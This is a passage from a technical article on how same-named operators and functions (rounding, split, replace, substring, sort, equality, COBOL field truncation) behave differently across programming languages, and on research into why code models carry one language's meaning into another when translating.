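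Among non-negative integers, exponentiation and bitwise XOR, the two meanings of `^`, give the same result only for `1 ^ 0`, which is 1 either way. Almost any test would therefore catch the mistake. With fractions, a test may not be necessary, because Python raises an error if either number is floating-point, and Java code with the same mistake does not compile. The mistake is silent only when both numbers are integers, as in an R formula for compound growth that happens to use whole numbers.

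Excel's `^` is usually translated into Python as `**`, but the two don't always give the same result. Python applies the power before the minus sign, so its documentation gives −1 as the result of `-1**2`. Excel applies the minus sign first and returns 1 for `=-1^2`.

### Storing a value in a COBOL field

COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks and government agencies still use, can change a number when storing it. Each numeric field has a PICTURE clause that sets how many digits the field holds. `PIC 99` allows two digits, and `PIC 999V9` allows three before the decimal point and one after. When storing a number, COBOL lines up its decimal point with the field's and cuts off any digits that don't fit.

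COBOL can drop digits from either end of a number when the receiving field is too small. Micro Focus, which sells COBOL compilers, documents that moving 163 into a two-digit field leaves 63. In IBM's *Assigning values to elementary data items (MOVE)*, moving 3.06 into a `PIC 999V9` field leaves 3.0. COBOL truncates here instead of rounding, so 3.09 would also become 3.0, whereas Python's `round(3.09, 1)` gives 3.1. An ordinary Python assignment keeps the value unchanged, so the COBOL statement `COMPUTE AMOUNT-B = AMOUNT-A` and the Python line `amount_b = amount_a` can store different amounts even though they look equivalent.

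ManualsOnline's *Handling Numeric Data* describes a COBOL `MOVE` from a field with eight digits before the decimal point to one with four. An amount of 1,234.56 is unchanged, but 12,345,678.90 becomes 5,678.90. The move changes every amount of 10,000 or more. COBOL's `ON SIZE ERROR` clause handles results that don't fit, but according to the manual, it can't be used with `MOVE`.

COBOL arithmetic statements can include an ON SIZE ERROR clause, which changes the result when a value doesn't fit its field. Fujitsu gives an example that adds 44 to a two-digit field containing 72. The sum, 116, doesn't fit, so COBOL leaves the field at 72 and runs the error-handling code. A Python translation that omits this check stores 116. Micro Focus' *Truncation Options* describes the result of such an overflow as undefined if the original COBOL lacks the clause.

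The result of storing a number in COBOL can also depend on compiler settings. When a program stores 263 in a one-byte binary field, one Micro Focus setting keeps the last two digits, 63, while another keeps 7, the remainder after dividing by 256. IBM has similar options. The program's text is the same in each case, so a code model that sees only the text can't tell which result to reproduce. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) presents a proof tool for comparing COBOL programs with their Python translations, but the tool doesn't model truncation on storing.

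Where the original COBOL program cuts a number to two digits, a translator might write `% 100` in Python. This correctly turns 163 into 63. But a signed two-digit COBOL field turns −163 into −63, while `-163 % 100` in Python is 37, because Python's remainder takes the sign of the divisor.

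## String, sorting, comparison and logical operations

Programs handle text as strings, which are sequences of characters. Many string functions share a name across several languages, but their results can differ when the text contains a second hyphen, ends in a comma or includes an emoji.

### Replacing text

Python's `replace` changes every match, according to *Built-in Types* in the Python documentation. JavaScript's `replace` changes only the first match if the pattern is a string, so the results differ when the pattern appears at least twice. *String.prototype.replaceAll*, by the team behind Google's V8 JavaScript engine, shows `'aabbcc'.replace('b', '_')` returning "aa_bcc", whereas Python returns "aa__cc".

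Java's `replace` also changes every match, according to *Class String* in the Java documentation, so a code model can keep the name when it translates Python into Java. JavaScript gained an equivalent, `replaceAll`, in 2021. Java also has a `replaceAll`, but it reads the pattern as a regular expression, in which a dot stands for any character. For `"1.5".replaceAll(".", ",")`, JavaScript returns "1,5" and Java returns ",,,".

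A much rarer difference comes from the replacement text. Judis, a web developer, shows that JavaScript replaces `$&` in that text with the matched string. Suppose a program puts a generated password into a settings file with `text.replace("PW", password)`. If the password is `x$&7`, Python writes `x$&7`, but JavaScript writes `xPW7`.

*A test-free semantic mistakes localization framework in Neural Code Translation* reproduces the whole function in which Codex, released in 2021, kept Python's `s.replace('-', '')`. The Python original takes a text `s` and a number `n`, removes the hyphens from `s`, counts how often each character occurs, measures the longest stretch without a repeated character, and picks the character at position `n % len(s)`.

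For the text "a-b-c" and n = 4, Python's `replace` removes both hyphens, leaving "abc", and the code returns "b" because the index is 4 % 3, or 1. JavaScript's `replace` removes only the first hyphen, leaving "ab-c", and the code returns "a" because the index is 4 % 4, or 0. The paper's correction is `s.replace(/-/g, '')`, which uses a regular expression with the `g` flag to replace every match.

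The same translation contained two more errors. Codex replaced Python's `Counter(s)`, which does the counting, with an empty table that the program never fills, so the result is wrong for almost any text. Codex also kept `%`, which is wrong only for some negative values of `n`. The paper attributes this to Python's remainder never being negative, which is true here only because the divisor is a length.

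### Splitting text

The function `split` cuts a string into pieces at a separator.

| Call | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| `"1,2,,3".split(",")` | "1", "2", "", "3" | "1", "2", "", "3" |
| `"1,2,,3,".split(",")` | "1", "2", "", "3", "" | "1", "2", "", "3" |
| `"1.2.3".split(".")` | "1", "2", "3" | no pieces |
| `"1,2,3".split(",", 1)` | "1", "2,3" | "1,2,3" |

Java's split drops empty pieces at the end, so the results differ when the text ends with the separator. According to a table in Chromium, Google's browser project, splitting ":" at the colon gives no pieces and splitting "a:::" gives only "a", but splitting ":::b" keeps the three empty pieces at the front.

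Suppose each line of a customer file has five comma-separated fields, and the last one, for notes, is sometimes blank. For a line without notes, `split(",")` returns five pieces in Python and four in Java. If the Java program reads the fifth piece, it stops with an error. If it only counts the pieces, for example to detect damaged records, it rejects a good record without any error message. In Java, `split(",", -1)` keeps the empty pieces.

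Splitting on a dot fails for a different reason. Python treats the separator as plain text, while Java treats it as a regular expression, where a dot matches any character. All five characters of "1.2.3" therefore count as separators, leaving only empty pieces, which Java drops. W3Docs, a tutorial site, uses the same string to show why Java programmers must escape the dot with `split("\\.")`. This mistake gives the wrong result for almost every input, so a single test should find it.

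The call in the last row of the table takes a second argument. In Python, this argument is the maximum number of cuts, and in Java it is the maximum number of pieces. JavaScript makes all the cuts and keeps at most that many pieces, so the same call returns only "1". The three results differ whenever the text contains the separator.

Python's `split()` without a separator splits text on runs of whitespace and ignores whitespace at either end. Programmers often translate it into Java as `split("\\s+")`, which also splits on runs of whitespace but keeps an empty string at the start if the text begins with a space. For `" 1 2"`, Java therefore returns an extra empty string before `"1"`. Users can easily include a leading space when they paste text into a form.

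### Taking part of a string

Java's `substring` takes an end position as its second argument, while C++'s `substr` takes a length. If the length runs past the end of the string, C++ returns the remaining characters, according to cppreference's *std::basic_string&lt;CharT,Traits,Allocator&gt;::substr*. Java raises an error when the end position is too large. Confusing the two is therefore more likely to cause a silent error when translating from Java to C++ than from C++ to Java.

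TransCoder, the translation model from 2020, made this mistake in a function that Jin and colleagues reproduce. The function takes a number as text and looks at its first i digits, for every i up to half the length. It counts how often the same i digits follow immediately. (It skips cases where either group starts with 0.) The Java code contains these lines:

```java
String s = N.substring(0, i);
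int l1 = s.length();
String t = N.substring(i, l1 + i);
```

TransCoder translated the last call as `N.substr(i, l1 + i)`. Since `l1` equals `i`, this requests 2`i` digits instead of `i`. The correct call is `N.substr(i, l1)`.

For "1111", the Java version returns 2, because "1" follows "1" and "11" follows "11". The C++ version returns 1. When i is 1, it compares "1" with "11" and finds no match. When i is 2, it requests four digits but gets only the remaining two, "11", which happen to match. For "1212", both versions return 1.

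The C++ version can find a match only when i is half the length. For random ten-digit numbers, the faulty call returns the wrong text for four of the five values of i, but the final count is wrong for only about 11% of the numbers, mostly those that start with a repeated digit.

The `substring` methods in JavaScript and Java both take a start and an end position. JavaScript's swaps the two if the start is larger, according to TC39's *Text Processing*, part of the JavaScript standard. `"abcdef".substring(4, 2)` therefore returns "cd" in JavaScript but raises an error in Java.

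### The length of a string

Languages also measure string length differently. Python counts code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Java and JavaScript count 16-bit units, and a character numbered above 65,535 needs two. Go counts bytes, and its usual encoding uses one to four per character.

| Text | Python | Java and JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| cafe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
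| café | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| ok👍 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 𠮷田 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Python and Go give different lengths for any text with an accented letter. Python and Java differ only if the text contains a character with a Unicode code point above 65,535, which includes most emoji and some rare Chinese characters. The last row of the table shows a variant spelling of the Japanese surname Yoshida.

Positions in a string also differ between languages. If a surname begins with 𠮷, `name[0:1]` in Python returns the whole character, but `name.substring(0, 1)` in Java returns half of it, which usually appears on screen as a question mark or an empty box.

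### Sorting

The A List Apart article *What I Talk About When I Talk About Sorting* sorts the numbers 33, 2, 98, 25 and 4 with JavaScript's `sort()` and gets 2, 25, 33, 4, 98. Python puts them in numerical order. MDN's *Array.prototype.sort()* explains that JavaScript converts the elements to strings by default before comparing them, so 25 comes before 4 because the character "2" comes before "4".

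JavaScript's default array sort correctly orders positive whole numbers that have the same number of digits. A list of recent years will sort correctly, but a list of ages may not, for example if it includes both 9 and 10. Typed arrays, which hold only numbers of one fixed type, sort numerically. MDN's *TypedArray.prototype.sort()* uses the example 40, 10, 50, 20 and 30, which would make a poor test because an ordinary array also sorts those numbers correctly. The usual way to sort an ordinary array numerically is `sort((a, b) => a - b)`.

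Sorting functions also differ in whether they change the original list. Python's `sorted(scores)` returns a new list and leaves `scores` unchanged, while JavaScript's `scores.sort()` reorders `scores` itself. If a model translates the first into the second, a later line that expects the first score to be the earliest one can read the wrong score. JavaScript's `toSorted()` avoids this. Copying `ranked = scores.sort()` from JavaScript to Python also fails, because Python's `sort` returns `None` instead of the list.

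Python and JavaScript usually sort lists of strings the same way. A List Apart quotes an older version of MDN's explanation, which said that JavaScript compares code points, but the current version says that it compares 16-bit units. The two orders differ for 👍 and the full-width letter Ａ, which appears in some Japanese text, but few testers would think to put both in a list. Python puts Ａ first because its code point is lower (65,313 against 128,077). JavaScript puts 👍 first because the first of its two units is only 55,357.

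### Equality

Python's `==` compares the characters of two strings, and its `is` operator checks whether they are the same object in memory. Java's `==` makes the same check as Python's `is`, so a Java program has to call `equals` to compare the characters.

A code model translating Python's `if answer == "yes":` into Java might write `if (answer == "yes")`. Python's `==` compares the text of the two strings, but Java's checks whether they are the same object, so the results differ only when strings with the same text are separate objects. This is normal in use, because Java creates a new string when a user types "yes", and the comparison is then false. It is unusual in simple tests, because Java keeps one shared copy of strings written in the code, so a test that calls the function with "yes" will normally pass.

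Java's `Integer` objects, which lists use to store whole numbers, have a similar problem. By default, Java reuses objects for numbers from −128 to 127. Comparing two entries with `==` therefore gives true if both hold 127, but usually gives false if both hold 128. A translation that compares stock levels this way might work for small shops but fail when the levels exceed 127.

JavaScript's `==` compares strings by their characters, as Python's does, but it can convert values of different types before comparing them, so `"5" == 5` is true in JavaScript and false in Python. Python compares lists by their contents, while JavaScript checks whether they are the same object, so `[1, 2] == [1, 2]` is true in Python and false in JavaScript.

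### Truth values and logical operators

Python and JavaScript both accept conditions that aren't comparisons, but they differ on which values count as false. The Python documentation lists zero, the empty string and the empty list among those values, so `if cart:` skips the code below it when `cart` is an empty list. JavaScript also treats zero and the empty string as false, but it treats an empty array as true. If the code below adds a delivery fee, a JavaScript translation that keeps the condition charges the fee for an empty cart. NaN counts as true in Python and false in JavaScript. Java accepts only true or false in a condition, so its compiler rejects a list as a condition.

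In Python, `x or y` returns x if x counts as true, and y otherwise. Programmers use this to fill in defaults, as in `timeout = timeout or 30`. JavaScript's `||` works the same way, though the two languages differ on which values count as true. C's `||` returns only 1 or 0, so the line `timeout = timeout || 30;` compiles in C but always sets the timeout to 1. The same line doesn't compile in Java.

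The logical "and" operator also returns different values in different languages. In Python, `count and total / count` gives 0 when `count` is 0 and the average otherwise, while C's `count && total / count` gives only 0 or 1.

Python also allows chained comparisons, so `0 <= age < 18` is true only for ages from 0 to 17. C and JavaScript accept the same expression but evaluate it from left to right. The first comparison gives true or false, which then counts as 1 or 0. Both are less than 18, so the condition is always true. A test with an age of 12 would pass despite this error, which a test with an adult's age would reveal.

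The precedence of "not" also differs between languages. Python parses `not a == b` as `not (a == b)`, while JavaScript parses `!a == b` as `(!a) == b`. With a = 2 and b = 3, the Python expression is true and the JavaScript expression is false. The two always agree when a and b are Booleans, so the error can go unnoticed until the code runs on numbers.

### How rare the diverging inputs are

The table lists diverging inputs from most to least common. This order is a rough judgment for business data in English, and the surrounding code can change it, as it did in TransCoder's function.

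| Operation | Languages | Diverging inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `or` and `and` returning an operand | Python, C | almost all numbers other than 0 and 1 |
| `split` at a dot | Python, Java | almost any text |
| `split` with a second argument | Python, Java, JavaScript | any text containing the separator |
| `substring` and `substr` | Java, C++ | most extracts that start after position 0 and stop before the end |
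| Default `sort` on numbers | Python, JavaScript | many lists with numbers of different lengths |
| "Not" before `==` | Python, JavaScript | many pairs of unequal numbers |
| `==` on strings | Python, Java | matching texts that are separate objects |
| `==` on lists | Python, JavaScript | matching lists that are separate objects |
| Chained comparison | Python, C, JavaScript | values outside the range |
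| `==` on `Integer` objects | Python, Java | equal numbers outside −128 to 127 |
| `replace` | Python, JavaScript | texts with two or more matches |
| `split` at a comma | Python, Java | texts that end in a comma |
| Empty list as a condition or before `or` | Python, JavaScript | empty lists |
| `==` between text and a number | Python, JavaScript | numbers stored as text |
| Length | Python, Java, JavaScript | texts with most emoji or certain rare characters |
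| NaN as a condition | Python, JavaScript | undefined results |
| `replace` with special replacement text | Python, JavaScript | replacements containing `$&` or a similar code |
| Default `sort` on strings | Python, JavaScript | lists mixing emoji with certain special characters |

An error near the top of the table does more harm per thousand inputs, but developers will probably find it before anyone uses the program. If one input in 10,000 gives a wrong result, a hundred random tests have a 1% chance of finding the error. A program that then handles 100,000 records a day will produce about ten wrong results daily.

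Hand-written tests may catch fewer of these errors than random ones, because they tend to contain short, tidy text with every field filled in. The data can also change after testing. A length check that worked for years on English names can start rejecting customers when the company expands to Japan.

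## Why a code model carries one language's meaning into another

A code model learns all its programming languages together, from one body of training text. This usually helps, because most of what is true of `for`, `if` or `+` in one language is also true in others. But it also leads to errors when the same name has different meanings in different languages.

### Shared tokens

The word `round` is often the same token in Python and Java. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and starts from that list whenever the token appears. When two languages share a token, training on text from either one adjusts the same embedding, so the model has to rely on the surrounding code to distinguish the languages.

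TransCoder, the translation model from 2020, depended on this overlap. Its developers had no matching pairs of programs to train it on, only separate collections of C++, Java and Python. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* describes three stages of training:

1. The model filled in tokens that the developers had hidden in programs from all three languages.
2. It restored functions in which they had hidden, removed or shuffled some of the tokens.
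3. It translated functions into another language and learned to recover the originals from its own translations.

TransCoder's first training stage gave code with similar meanings similar representations inside the model, whatever the language. Its developers credit this to the tokens that the languages share, which they call "anchor points". These include keywords such as `for` and `while`, digits, mathematical operators and the English words in a program's messages. TransCoder did better when its training text included programmers' comments, because comments contain more shared words.

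An anchor point helps only if it means the same thing in both languages. Python and Java programs both use `%` to pick out even numbers or every tenth record, so treating the two operators as equivalent works well on most code. But they can give different results for negative numbers, and nothing in the first stage signals this difference.

The third stage can even reinforce an error. If the model turns Python's `round(x)` into `Math.round(x)` and then turns that back into `round(x)`, it recovers the original exactly, even though the Java version is wrong for 2.5.

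TransCoder did carry operators across. It sometimes wrote `/` in Python where the program needed `//`. It also copied C++'s `!` into Java and applied it to an integer. In C++, `!n` is true when n is 0, but Java's `!` accepts only true or false, so the compiler rejects the line. (The developers give `~` as the correct translation, but that operator flips every binary digit of the number. The Java check should be `n == 0`.)

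Natural languages have a similar problem with false friends, words that look the same but differ in meaning. Dutch *brand*, for example, means "fire". Sharing such words doesn't seem to harm a model overall. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs of languages and varied how many tokens the two languages shared. Models with shared tokens did better on two tests of language understanding than models without any, and results generally improved as the overlap grew. Giving every language its own vocabulary would remove useful anchor points along with the misleading ones.

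In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained four small Dutch–English models that differed in which words had one embedding for both languages and which had two. They then compared the probability each model assigned to a false friend in a Dutch sentence with the probability it assigned to a word that exists only in Dutch. The models assigned higher probabilities to false friends such as *brand*, but only when the false friend had a single embedding. Much of this difference came from how common the word was in English, where it means something else.

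Bilingual people read words with the same form and meaning in both languages, such as *winter*, faster than other words, but they read false friends at the same speed as other words or more slowly.

Something similar to the Dutch result could happen when a model has just written `Math.` in a Java program. Python programs often use `round`, which may make the model more likely to write `round` than the rarer `rint`. This is a guess, since the experiment involved no code and measured only how predictable a word was.

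### Shared representations

The model passes a token's embedding through a series of layers, often several dozen, which adjust its numbers to fit the surrounding text. If these layers represented Java and Python separately, a shared token would cause few errors.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied the internals of CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their methods, the logit lens, converts the numbers from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer. They applied it while CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. The middle layers produced words such as "range", "interval" and "until", which are not keywords in Java or Rust.

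The model seems to have represented the general idea of a range before it selected Rust's range symbol. If it does the same with rounding, the general idea might be "round to the nearest integer", which leaves out the rule for ties.

Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons that serve a single language. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that is active for some inputs and inactive for others. They ran text in eleven programming and markup languages and in English through each model, picked out the neurons that were active mainly for one or two languages, and switched them off. Switching off neurons that served only Java would make the model worse at predicting Java without affecting its predictions in other languages.

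In Llama 3.1, most languages had neurons that could be separated from those of other languages, but Java and C# were difficult because switching off their neurons also affected other languages. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons stood out clearly. These models' knowledge of Java therefore seems to be mixed with their knowledge of similar languages. Neurons specific to a single programming language were mostly in the last few layers, where the model selects a token.

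The same researchers found that C# programs had the representations most similar to those of other languages, while Python matched fewer of them. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, question comparisons of this kind because even random pairs of programs had similar representations. On a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction, these pairs averaged between 0.74 and 0.98 in the three models they tested. Program length also varied between languages, from about 280 characters on average for Python solutions to about 1,700 for Rust, and in one model a language's similarity to English followed the length of its programs almost perfectly.

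After correcting for both, they found no single language at the center. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions of the problems, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away.

They also tested each language as a go-between. They converted the representations of, say, Rust and Java programs into the form the model uses for a third language, and checked whether solutions to the same problem still matched. Six languages, including PHP, C++ and Java, worked about equally well for matching programs with other programs, while Ruby and Python worked best for matching English with programs.

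The two studies disagree about which language is central, if any, but both found structure that spans languages. Diera and colleagues point out that their measurements don't show what a model uses when it writes code. Switching off neurons gives more direct evidence, but that experiment tested how well the models predict whole files, not how they handle `round`. No model in either study has more than 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger models may separate languages better.

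A meaning can also carry over when the words look different. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) asked 16 models for five meanings of each of 100 words in nine languages. In one of their examples, the French word *cravate*, which means only a necktie, refers to something that ties trees together, as the English word "tie" could. On average, 20% to 41% of the meanings were wrong for the language, depending on the model. In a separate check, English dictionaries supported about 70% of the meanings that the other languages' dictionaries didn't.

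Requiring exactly five meanings inflates these rates, because a model has to invent some if the word has fewer. Still, the result may help explain why models replace Fortran's `ANINT` with `np.round`. The names have little in common, but both functions fit the general idea of rounding.

### The pull toward Python

Code models sometimes write in the wrong language altogether. *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema et al., 2025) measured this for ten models on six datasets, with about 75,000 programs in 16 languages. In one case, CodeLlama wrote a Python function when given the opening lines of a Java class and asked for a Java function.

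On Moumoula and colleagues' main set of code-writing tasks, the share of programs in the wrong language ranged from 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B to 25.7% for StarCoder2 15B. These programs usually had valid syntax for the language they were in. Python was the most common wrong language for five of the ten models, Java for four and JavaScript for one, so the researchers overstate their results when they call Python a "universal attractor".

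Code written in the wrong language is much easier to notice than a silent error. A Java compiler rejects a Python function at once, and a programmer can see the problem without running the code. This mistake was also rare in translation, where every model used the right language at least 98% of the time.

The study's tools identified the language of each program but did not check whether the code assumed another language's rules. A line such as `Math.round(price)` therefore counts as a success because it is Java. A model that sometimes switches entirely to Python might also apply Python's meanings while writing Java, but these figures can't show whether it does.

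Translations from Python can't settle the question either, because the model may just copy `round` from the source program. A better test would be to translate from C to Java and look for Java code that would be correct only if its functions and operators worked as they do in Python.

A model's ability to distinguish between languages also seems fragile. When Moumoula and colleagues tested a version of StarCoder2 that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, the share of programs in the right language fell from 74% to 52%.

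### How little training text separates the meanings

A model learns by predicting text, and most source code doesn't include the results of running it. A Python file may contain `round(price)` and a Java file `Math.round(price)`, but neither shows the result for a price of 2.5, so nothing in the two files indicates that the functions differ.

Some differences between languages do show up in the code people write. To take the characters from position i up to j, a Java programmer writes `substring(i, j)` and a C++ programmer writes `substr(i, j - i)`. A model trained on enough of both can learn the subtraction without seeing a result. To step backward through a list and wrap around at the start, Java programmers often write `((i - 1) % n + n) % n`, which Python programmers have no reason to do. Differences in rounding rarely show up this way, because most programmers write the same line whichever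 rule their language follows.

If this is right, models should learn the difference between `substring` and `substr` more easily than the difference between two rounding functions. TransCoder got `substr` wrong in 2020, but it was small and trained on far less text than current models.

Examples that do show results often don't reveal how same-named functions differ. Python's `round` and Java's `Math.round` agree on more than 99% of prices, so worked examples with random prices would nearly always show the same result for both.

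Documentation is more useful than ordinary code for learning how `round` handles ties, because its writers deliberately include them as examples. Python's manual gives the result for 0.5, and programmers have argued about the rule in public for years, so a large model has probably seen it explained. But ordinary uses of `round` must greatly outnumber explanations of the rule, and those uses don't show how ties are rounded. This argument is based on how the functions work, without a count of what training sets contain.

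### A test with swapped operators

Ordinary code makes it hard to tell whether a model is following a language's rules or patterns it learned in training, since both usually lead to the same answer. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing the rules. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small version of C. Each prompt contains a program and a formal description of what every operator does, and the model must work out the final values of the variables.

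In the swapped version, the description exchanges the meanings of familiar operators. `+` subtracts and `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies, and `<` means "greater than". Take this program:

```c
i = 1;
s = 0;
while (i < 4) {
    s = s + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

With the usual meanings, `s` ends as 6. With the swapped meanings, the loop never starts because 1 is not greater than 4, so `s` stays 0. A model that ignored the description would still answer 6.

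Another version keeps the usual operations but writes them with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in training data. The model has to look up every symbol, but none has a familiar meaning that conflicts with its definition. This version therefore controls for the difficulty of following a formal description.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models. They summarize the results as accuracy of up to 90% with standard meanings, and drops of as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the meanings change and the programs grow more complex. Individual results vary more widely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs that the researchers adapted by hand, with the rules written in one of two notations.

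| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

In the last two columns, QwQ answered 86% of the questions correctly with symbols it had hardly ever seen, but only 7% with familiar symbols that had new meanings. So it could follow the description as long as the description didn't contradict what the symbols normally mean. Llama 3.3 got almost everything wrong with the new meanings, even when it reasoned step by step.

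Writing the same swapped rules in the other notation changed some models' scores greatly. QwQ's rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. This suggests that a model's success depends partly on how a rule is presented.

The swap had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro with short programs. With automatically generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, its accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Unfamiliar symbols also lowered its accuracy from 69% to 47%, so much of the difficulty came from applying any new rules over a long program. All eleven models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

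Tracing a program takes many steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore tried an easier task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asking models only whether a program breaks a rule and, if so, which one. For example, if `*` and `/` swap meanings, `6 * 0` breaks the rule against dividing by zero, while `6 / 0` is a valid multiplication. The open models they tested still did especially badly with swapped meanings and with unfamiliar symbols.

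The test is harder than real translation in two respects. First, the swap is far more extreme than any difference between Python and Java. A swapped `+` gives a different result for almost every pair of numbers, while Java's `Math.round` differs from Python's `round` only on some inputs. Second, the models had never read programs in the swapped language, whereas they have read a vast amount of Java and have had the chance to learn its rules.

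The experiment's task was easier than translating a program in one respect, because the prompt contained the correct rules, which a translation request normally doesn't. The task also differed in that the models predicted what a program would do instead of writing one, and a model may write correct Java that it can't trace accurately. The experiment shows that a familiar meaning can override a rule stated in the prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real languages.

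### Negative transfer in people

Programmers who learn a second language make similar mistakes. In the study in *It's Like Python But*, 20 graduate students who knew some Python worked through lessons on R, a language for statistics. One lesson involved the `[` operator, which selects part of a table. In pandas, a Python data library, `df[0:5]` gives the first five rows. In R, `df[1:5]` gives the first five columns, and selecting rows requires a comma, as in `df[1:5, ]`. Leaving out the comma produces no error message if the table has at least five columns.

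Some students carried over the meaning of a dot from another language. In R's `read.csv` function, the dot is just part of the name. One student took `read` for an object with a function inside it, as it would be in Python, and another thought `read` was a module.

The researchers recorded 398 remarks as the students thought aloud. About 36% concerned knowledge from another language, and two-thirds of those involved negative transfer. The two-thirds figure is partly due to the lessons, which pointed out differences between Python and R. The researchers counted a remark as negative transfer if it showed a student learning one of those differences.

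None of the 20 students could identify the code that selects the first row of a table in R before the lessons, but all of them could afterward. It seems they mainly lacked the rule and only needed to be told it.

The apparent contrast between the students and the models in the swapped-operator experiment may come from how they were tested. The students took a multiple-choice test right after the lesson, and the models also did well on multiple choice. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked the models to match formal rules with plain descriptions, most were almost perfect. Many failed when they had to apply the rules they were given to a whole program. A fair comparison would require watching the students write R a week later.

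Other researchers have used research on second-language learning to understand these mistakes. Teach Computing's *Summary of Semantic Transfer in Programming Languages* (2020) describes Ethel Tshukudu and Quintin Cutts's interview study of five people moving from Python to Java. Tshukudu's *Understanding conceptual transfer in students learning a new programming language* (2022) adapts theories of learning a second natural language. *Knowledge Transfer and False Friends* (Du, Schantong and Siegmund, 2025) makes the comparison with false friends explicit in a study of students moving from C to Java.

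### Missing rules, unused rules and copied mistakes

A model that translates `round` as `Math.round` may never have learned how each function rounds ties. It may have learned this but fail to apply it when generating code. Or it may be copying programmers who made the same mistake.

The models failed on swapped operators even with the rules in the prompt, so missing information about the rules can't be the whole explanation. It could still explain many errors in real translation, where nobody supplies the rules. This seems most likely for small models and languages with little public code, such as COBOL.

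TransCoder provides some evidence that a model can have learned the right operator but still rank a wrong one higher. When it generated a single translation from Java to Python, choosing the most likely token at each step, 35.0% of its translations passed the tests. When it generated 25 candidates, at least one passed for 68.7% of the functions. The extra candidates fixed errors such as `/` in place of `//`. This evidence isn't conclusive, since one of 25 attempts may be right by luck.

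Copying can't easily explain the errors with swapped operators, because there were no programs in the swapped language to copy mistakes from. Copying is a more plausible explanation for `floor(x + 0.5)`, a faulty rounding formula that both programmers and Claude Opus 5.5 have used. But the formula is also an obvious first attempt for anyone who thinks of rounding as ordinary mathematics, so the model may have arrived at it the same way people did.

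Models may also learn from training text to keep names when they translate code. GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial site that Kargaran and colleagues used for their experiments, publishes solutions to the same problem in up to seven languages, with the same structure and variable names. A model trained on many such sets will learn to change as little as possible. This usually works, but it would cause errors with same-named functions that behave differently, even if every program on the site were correct.

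A more direct test would ask one model to do three things: state Java's rule for rounding ties, give the result of `Math.round(2.5)`, and translate a Python program that uses `round` into Java. A model that fails the first task probably lacks the rule. If it fails only the translation, it has the rule but doesn't apply it there. Testing whether the model copies programmers' mistakes would also require comparing its results on functions that programmers often confuse and on functions they rarely confuse.

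None of these studies ran that test on a real pair of languages. For the strongest current models, the most likely explanation seems to be that they know the difference between the languages but don't use that knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated most, but not all, of the Fortran snippets with `ANINT` or `NINT`, and it would be odd for it to get some right if it had never learned how Fortran rounds.

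## How often models make these errors

Researchers have two ways to measure how often code models confuse same-named functions. They can collect failed translations of every kind and calculate the share caused by these confusions, which was between about 1% and 4% in two studies of older models. They can also select code that contains a particular function and count how often a model mistranslates it, which gives a targeted rate. In an October 2026 experiment of this kind, one of the strongest models was wrong about 69% of the time.

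### Shares of failures in older models

In 2023, Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 6,197 translations between C, C++, Go, Java and Python, and 1,558 of them failed. Eight people spent 630 hours in total finding out why. Some programs had several bugs, so they labeled 1,748. The table shows some of their categories, with approximate counts calculated from rounded percentages.

| Cause | Share of bugs | Number |
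|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule of the target language | 24.3% | 425 |
| Reading the input incorrectly | 18.1% | 316 |
| Wrong data type | 11.5% | 201 |
| Missing import | 8.6% | 150 |
| Replacing a library call with other code that behaves differently | 3.8% | 66 |
| Replacing a library call with another call that behaves differently | 3.3% | 58 |
| Wrong operator | 0.6% | 10 |

Most errors with same-named functions and operators should fall in the last two rows, which add up to 3.9%, or about 68 bugs. But those rows also contain other errors, such as GPT-4 replacing Java's `substring`, which returns text, with Go's `strings.IndexByte`, which returns a position.

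The example of a wrong operator does show this kind of error. GPT-4 translated Python's `i // 10` as `i / 10` in Java. Pan and colleagues suggest applying `Math.floor` to the result, but this doesn't help with integers, because Java has already dropped the fraction. When `i` is −7, Python gives −1, while Java gives 0 with or without `Math.floor`.

Some related errors are counted in other rows of the table. GPT-4 translated Python's 64-bit `float` as Java's 32-bit `Float`, and the Java program failed a test with a large number. The researchers classified this as a wrong data type. They would probably have classified an overflowing multiplication the same way, although `*` is a same-named operator.

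Mismatched library calls made up about 16% of the bugs in translations from Java to Python, but the researchers found none in translations from C++.

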